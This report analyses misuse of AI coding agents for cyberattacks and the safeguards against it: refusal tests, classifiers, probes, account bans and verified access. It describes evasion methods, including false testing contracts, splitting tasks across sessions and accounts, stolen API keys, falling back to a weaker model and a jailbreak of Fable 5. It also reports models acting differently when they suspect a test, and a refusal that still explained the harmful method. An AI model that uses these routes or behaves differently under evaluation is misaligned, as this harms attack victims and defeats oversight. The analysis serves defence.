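Some of the best evidence about cover stories comes from tests on elections. In these tests, Anthropic's reviewers noted that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to sympathetic explanations, including claims of authorised security testing, when the requested output could do harm whatever the intent. They did not think the outputs they reviewed gave meaningful help. Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code test in the same system card, so a model can apparently become stricter about plain requests while becoming more trusting of excuses.

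The election tests are also relevant to decomposition. Anthropic found that Opus 5 recognised more consistently than Opus 4.8 when a harmless-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. For example, Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate in the voices of invented people, because they could be used as templates for fake grassroots support. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing a user who repeatedly reworded a request for a list of fabricated supporters, but its refusals described how someone could construct the list, so a test that counted only refusals would record them as a success.

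### Reminders that the harness adds

A developer can also make refusals more likely without retraining the model, by having the harness add text to the model's context. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic ran the Claude Code test with and without two such additions. One was a system prompt with extra instructions. The other was a reminder to consider whether a file was malicious, which the harness attached to the result each time the model read a file.

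| Model | Malicious requests refused, without → with both additions | Legitimate requests helped with, without → with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 48.2% → 84.3% | 94.4% → 98.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% → 95.1% | 96.6% → 98.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% → 96.7% | 84.9% → 86.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% → 97.4% | 93.1% → 96.5% |

The added text made a larger difference than a new generation of model did, as Opus 4.1 with the text refused more malicious requests than Opus 4.5 without it. The models must already have been able to recognise many of the malicious requests they had accepted, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 could in the earlier experiment with an added safety step. With the text, all four models also helped with slightly more of the legitimate requests, perhaps because it clarified which kinds of security work were acceptable.

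Anthropic tested the two additions together, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the file reminder. *Claude Code*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview card, gives refusal rates of 96.7 per cent for Mythos Preview without the reminder and 80.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 with it. Because these rates come from different models, comparing them does not isolate the reminder's effect either.

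The company has since removed the reminder. It began with models where the reminder no longer gave a measurable security benefit, and by the time of the Opus 4.8 card it had concluded that this was true of every model in Claude Code. That card does not compare scores with and without the reminder. Opus 4.8 refused 95.1 per cent of the malicious requests with only the system prompt, so the reminder could have improved that score only slightly.

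A reminder that appears only when the model opens a file can do little in a test where the user types the harmful request. To measure its benefit, the test would need cases where the only sign of harm was in a file. Anthropic does not say whether the test included such cases. If it didn't, the reminder could still help against an attacker who kept half-finished malware in the project folder, even if it made no difference in the test.

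The reminder probably never gave much protection against a criminal's own instruction file. Claude Code attached it to files the model opened with a tool, not to the CLAUDE.md file loaded at launch. It would have appeared if the model later opened the attacker's notes, a scope file or a stolen database. The reminder was also about malicious files, and a manual of penetration-testing methods is not malicious in the way a virus is.

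The system prompt is present throughout the session, so it can influence how the model treats an instruction file. But the harness supplies it, so an attacker who sends requests to the model from his own program can leave it out. Some of the accounts Anthropic banned sent requests this way. The scores without additions are more relevant to such attackers, but the four 2026 cards compared above report Claude Code results only with the system prompt.

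### Training on harmful agent sessions

Developers can teach an agent to refuse by training it on whole sessions, including instruction files, commands and results, instead of single messages and replies.

The developer first sets up an imitation of a company's network on isolated machines and gives the agent a job that would be criminal in real life. Different versions put the evidence of harm in different places, such as the typed request, the project file, or a ransom note that the agent finds halfway through. The harness records every step the agent takes, and a human or another model then marks where in the recording the agent had enough evidence to stop. Training makes stopping at that point more likely, either by showing the model a corrected version of the session or by giving a low score to runs that continue past it.

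Choosing when the model should stop is the hard part, because stopping too early teaches it to refuse network scans, while stopping too late means the attacker already has the stolen passwords. As in ordinary refusal training, the developer also needs harmless examples. Here, these are sessions in which the model uses nearly the same commands for honest work and earns a high score for finishing.

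The score must also cover the agent's actions, not just its messages to the user. A scoring model given only the final message would reward an agent that wrote a refusal but carried out the request anyway.

There is little public evidence of how well this works in commercial coding agents. After the Mexican breach, Anthropic said it fed examples of malicious activity back into Claude, but it did not say whether the examples were whole sessions. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 may be partly due to this kind of training, but newer models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic did not isolate the effect of any one change when it reported the Claude Code scores.

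### Training on reasons

A model trained on recorded attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks. If every harmful training session has a false testing contract in CLAUDE.md, the model may learn to reject the contract there but still accept it in a skill. Developers can instead teach the model why certain actions are wrong, in the hope that it will apply those reasons to new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using older Claude models. In one, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's misbehaviour to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. The model had apparently learned something about the reasons for a choice that it could apply to its own conduct.

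Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour.

That last result is a reason for caution about the Claude Code scores. If a developer trains on prompts that resemble its misuse test, the refusal rate can rise without making the model any safer against an attacker who works differently. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that its alignment assessment, which covers the model's broader behaviour, avoids the prompts and detailed scenarios used in training, except where marked. Its description of the Claude Code test includes no such statement.

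The results of *Teaching Claude Why* do not transfer directly to criminal use. The paper used fictional dilemmas to test whether the model itself would misbehave, whereas a coding agent steered by a criminal is doing what its user asks. A model that understands why it shouldn't steal data may still help a criminal who has persuaded it that the data's owner hired him. Training on reasons seems most promising for requests that no contract could justify, such as pricing stolen patient records.

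### Does better behaviour carry over to new situations?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on cases like the test. Broader training worked well in the experiments on older models, but if Lindsey is right, developers can't count on it to work everywhere.

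In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 4.7 (95.1 per cent against 91.1 per cent) but fewer harmful computer-use tasks (81.7 per cent against 89.3 per cent). Anthropic attributes the decline mainly to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without checking it for harmful intent. For example, it was more likely to treat collecting public data as a simple technical job. Attackers rely on the same tendency when they describe an intrusion as a series of routine tasks.

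Opus 5 showed the reverse pattern in the September card, with the lowest refusal rate of four models on malicious coding and the highest on harmful computer use. In the July card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 "cooperates with misuse less than all other models we tested" in its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated situations. Yet it refused slightly fewer malicious coding requests than any other model in that card. The tests cover different subjects, which may explain some of the difference. But a good result in one setting is not enough to predict behaviour in another, and training on typed requests may not cover instruction files.

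Models may also behave differently outside tests. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 6 per cent of runs in the company's most realistic evaluation of misalignment and misuse, significantly more than earlier models did. The model's internal state also largely distinguished tests from real use by Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post from November, examined the company's audit of a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the automated judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

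These percentages come from the behavioural audit, so they don't measure how often a model recognised the Claude Code test. It is also unclear whether recognition would raise or lower the score. A model that suspects a test might refuse because it expects a grader to disapprove of compliance, or comply because it believes no real victim exists. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2.

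## What can catch misuse that the model does not refuse, and at what cost?

When a model agrees to a malicious request, the company that runs it can still block the reply, notice a pattern in the account's activity or ban the user. Anthropic uses several such checks, but they also interrupt security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's.

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
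|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The model's internal state as it works | Whether the user has permission |
| Misuse classifier | The text of a conversation | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Summary across sessions | One account's activity over days or weeks | Work spread over accounts that the provider can't link |
| Investigation and ban | Logs, network details and outside tips | Accounts that no alarm or tip points to |
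| Verified access | Who the customer is | What the customer, or a thief with the customer's login, goes on to attack |

### Probes and classifiers

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which change as it processes the text. An activation probe uses some of these numbers to detect misuse. The simplest kind multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and flags the activity if the total passes a threshold. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless activity. The model calculates the numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can check everything the model processes.

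A misuse classifier reads the conversation itself, which is slower and more expensive than using a probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company combines the two. A probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a classifier. The system then blocks or allows the conversation based on both results.

Anthropic trained its classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, versions of those exchanges that imitated the evasion methods it worried about most, and a growing set of attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which resemble the documented intrusions.

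Developers can also correct a classifier without retraining the main model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. This took several weeks and reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85 per cent.

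After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use. "Prohibited use" includes ransomware, other malware and data theft. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, writing exploits and moving between machines inside a network. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems. "Benign use" includes fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin.

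This policy makes the cover story that worked in many of the criminal cases largely irrelevant. A false testing contract makes an attack look like a penetration test, but Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block penetration tests too. The model itself may still be open to persuasion. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

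The classifiers' cybersecurity categories don't cover scams or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other kinds of harm. Since September, Fable 5.1 has allowed anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Having the source code is only a rough sign that someone is a defender, because anyone can download the source of an open-source program that thousands of companies run.

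A block also doesn't necessarily end the attacker's session. On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the attacker can continue with the weaker model. The intrusions in Anthropic's September threat report all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so attackers can do serious damage without Fable.

### What the published figures cover

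When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards blocked 100 per cent of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them, according to SC Media. More than 1,000 hours of deliberate attempts to evade them produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. Fable 5.1's classifiers also caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own evaluation, which used examples the company chose itself.

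Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99 per cent figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier would block new ones.

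Anthropic gives no comparable percentage for false alarms in cybersecurity. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats the company's statement that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in under 5 per cent of sessions, but that figure also covers biology and chemistry, and it counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. As of September, Anthropic's help page on billing listed biology, the copying of models and AI development as the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, so the rate for cybersecurity must be higher.

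Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than under Fable 5's previous ones. Part of the reduction comes from allowing vulnerability searches that Anthropic used to block, which is a policy change rather than an improvement in the classifier's accuracy. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Neither percentage shows how many honest users the safeguards still interrupt.

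### One hundred malicious sessions in a million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 sessions in 1,000,000 are malicious, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious sessions and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one in twelve flagged sessions would be malicious.

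Banning every flagged user automatically would punish eleven honest people for each attacker. Having a person review each session instead would take about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, at ten minutes per session. Ten minutes may not be enough for a session with hundreds of commands, particularly when the reviewer has to work out whether a testing contract exists.

A second automatic check can shorten the review queue. If it kept 90 per cent of the malicious sessions and cleared 95 per cent of the honest ones, reviewers would need about 22 hours to check the remaining 81 malicious and 50 honest sessions. Nine more attacks would be missed. These figures assume that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both react to the same security vocabulary, the second will clear far fewer honest sessions.

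The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users receive the alarms. A detector for hacking seldom flags someone designing a shopping site. If 10,000 of the million sessions were honest security work and all the false alarms fell on them, the rate for those users would be 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If each session carried the same independent risk, a tester with twenty sessions a month would have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that month.

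### Joining sessions and banning accounts

An attacker usually needs more than one session, so the provider has more than one opportunity to detect the misuse. The Mexican attacker used 34 sessions. A detector that caught only one malicious session in ten would have a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 34 independent sessions. The real chance would be lower because one attacker's sessions resemble each other, so a method that gets past the detector once will probably get past it again.

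Joining the sessions can also reveal misuse that no single session shows. In the earlier example, seeing the five tasks together could raise the probability of malice from 3 to 71 per cent. Cisco Talos found attackers splitting risky work across several sessions and files, and considered this an effective way around the models' guardrails. A summary of the account's activity could show that work as a whole, if the provider has kept the records and the attacker has stayed on one account.

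Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts relied on such summaries. Guru and colleagues scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage, then added the three scores. Multiplying them, as traditional risk formulas do, would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Investigators want to find that person early.

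The study also suggests that reviewers should first read alarms for movement between machines inside a network. The few accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of that difference may be built into the score, which counts the model's contribution to the harm. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). Bursts of network scanning are common among both honest testers and amateurs, while work deep inside a network gives an investigator more to examine.

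Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes in response, and is developing signals to detect agents that run many steps alone or choose their next target. Such a signal might have helped against the 2025 espionage campaign, in which many of the individual requests looked routine. It would also flag the automated testing systems that legitimate security companies build.

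All this requires keeping customers' data. According to Forrester, Fable 5 came with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. Some businesses objected, and since September Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This system keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. They are well placed to recognise traffic that nobody in their company sent. But if the customer is the attacker, that review is useless, and Anthropic has to rely on its automated checks.

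A ban comes after an investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts after the Mexican breach, but by then the attacker had been inside government networks for weeks. A ban does not recover stolen data or stop the person from opening another account under a different name.

### What honest defenders lose

Security professionals quickly noticed that the classifiers also affected legitimate work. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker model. Those tasks closely match what Anthropic lists as benign. Lee was describing only his own initial testing, and the classifiers have changed since. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet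 5.

Refusals by the model add to the burden on defenders. In Campbell and colleagues' study of students defending networks, older models refused about 12 per cent of requests overall. These refusals are only loosely comparable to Fable's rerouting, because a rerouted user still gets an answer from Opus while a refused user gets nothing. In either case, a defender in the middle of an attack may not have time to try again.

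Anthropic's rules are inconsistent about some of this work. Its list of categories classifies taking malware apart to study it as benign. But the October version of *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for Anthropic's verified-access scheme, warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and invites affected professionals to apply for access. One explanation is that the classifiers often can't distinguish studying malware from improving it, since both put the same code in the model's context.

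### Who can get verified access

Verified access moves the question of permission out of the conversation. The provider checks who the customer is in advance and then relaxes the classifiers for that customer. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered three levels:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
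| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

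These requirements exclude some honest people. A freelance tester who applies as an individual can get Defense Access but not permission to run penetration tests, however experienced she is. A new firm with one employee may be unable to get Red Team Access unless it already has a recognised credential. A firm that has joined still needs separate approval to test for clients. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That could exclude a contractor who protects a defence ministry, even though the Russian espionage group in the September report targeted such institutions.

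Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work. Relaxing a classifier doesn't change the model's training, so a model that tends to refuse security requests may still do so.

The scheme verifies the customer's identity much better than it verifies that each attack is authorized. An internal testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the published requirements don't include Anthropic contacting that person. A verified tester could still attack a system without permission, but would be doing it under their real name, on an account whose data Anthropic normally retains, which is a strong deterrent for most people.

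A criminal can also have a good reputation. According to Anthropic, one suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had a genuine record as a bounty hunter that would have strengthened an application.

### Stolen keys and spare accounts

Attackers can avoid identity checks by using someone else's identity. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from several victims and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. To an automated system, this traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business with an ordinary history. Unless the business noticed the extra usage, the provider had to recognise the attacks from their content or from a sudden change in the account's behaviour.

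The verification programme's security rules partly address this. Until 15 December 2026, keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and after that date the programme bans them. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require customers to turn such keys off. A seven-day limit would have cut the three-week theft to one week at most, unless the intruder was still inside the victim's systems and could steal the replacement. But most of Anthropic's customers are not in the programme, so these rules don't apply to them.

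A stolen key mixes an attacker's work with a real customer's, but an attacker with several accounts can spread the work so thinly that no single account may look suspicious. Providers can look for payment details, internet addresses or files that the accounts share. If the attacker leaves no such links and every request resembles honest work, the limit that Sun and colleagues proved applies.

### Are the checks futile?

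No provider oversees an attacker who runs an uncensored model on his own computer. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Cisco Talos's study switched to one after a refusal, and it did the work. Attackers can also turn to rival companies' models. When Anthropic reviewed Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, it found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards mainly inconvenience honest users.

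This objection is convincing for simple tasks but less so for difficult ones, because attackers have shown that they value the best models. CyberXero kept resetting his Claude sessions after refusals, and the Mexican attacker kept rephrasing, though both could have switched to a model that refuses less often. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies to try to reach one unreleased Claude model. Such effort would be unusual if free models worked just as well.

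Detection also disrupts attackers. A ban can interrupt an intrusion halfway through, and the provider can use its records to warn victims and tell other companies what to look for. If an attacker moves to a private model, the provider no longer gets those records. A provider that blocks suspicious requests immediately may therefore learn less about an operation than one that watches for a few days, but watching gives the attacker more time inside the victim's network.

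There is little direct evidence that the safeguards deter attackers. Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos is encouraging, but its September report covers activity only up to August, when Fable had been on general release for about two months. Attackers may have tried Fable, triggered the classifiers and continued on Opus. If so, the safeguards limited the damage but did not prevent the attacks.

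Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In its example, a model that found the Log4Shell flaw before anyone knew about it would have posed a serious risk, but finding the flaw today would score zero because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that blocks a capability is worth less once other models offer that capability.

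In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, according to SC Media. If that is right, Anthropic's restrictions give defenders until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027 to fix flaws. Each false alarm that interrupts a defender slows that work.
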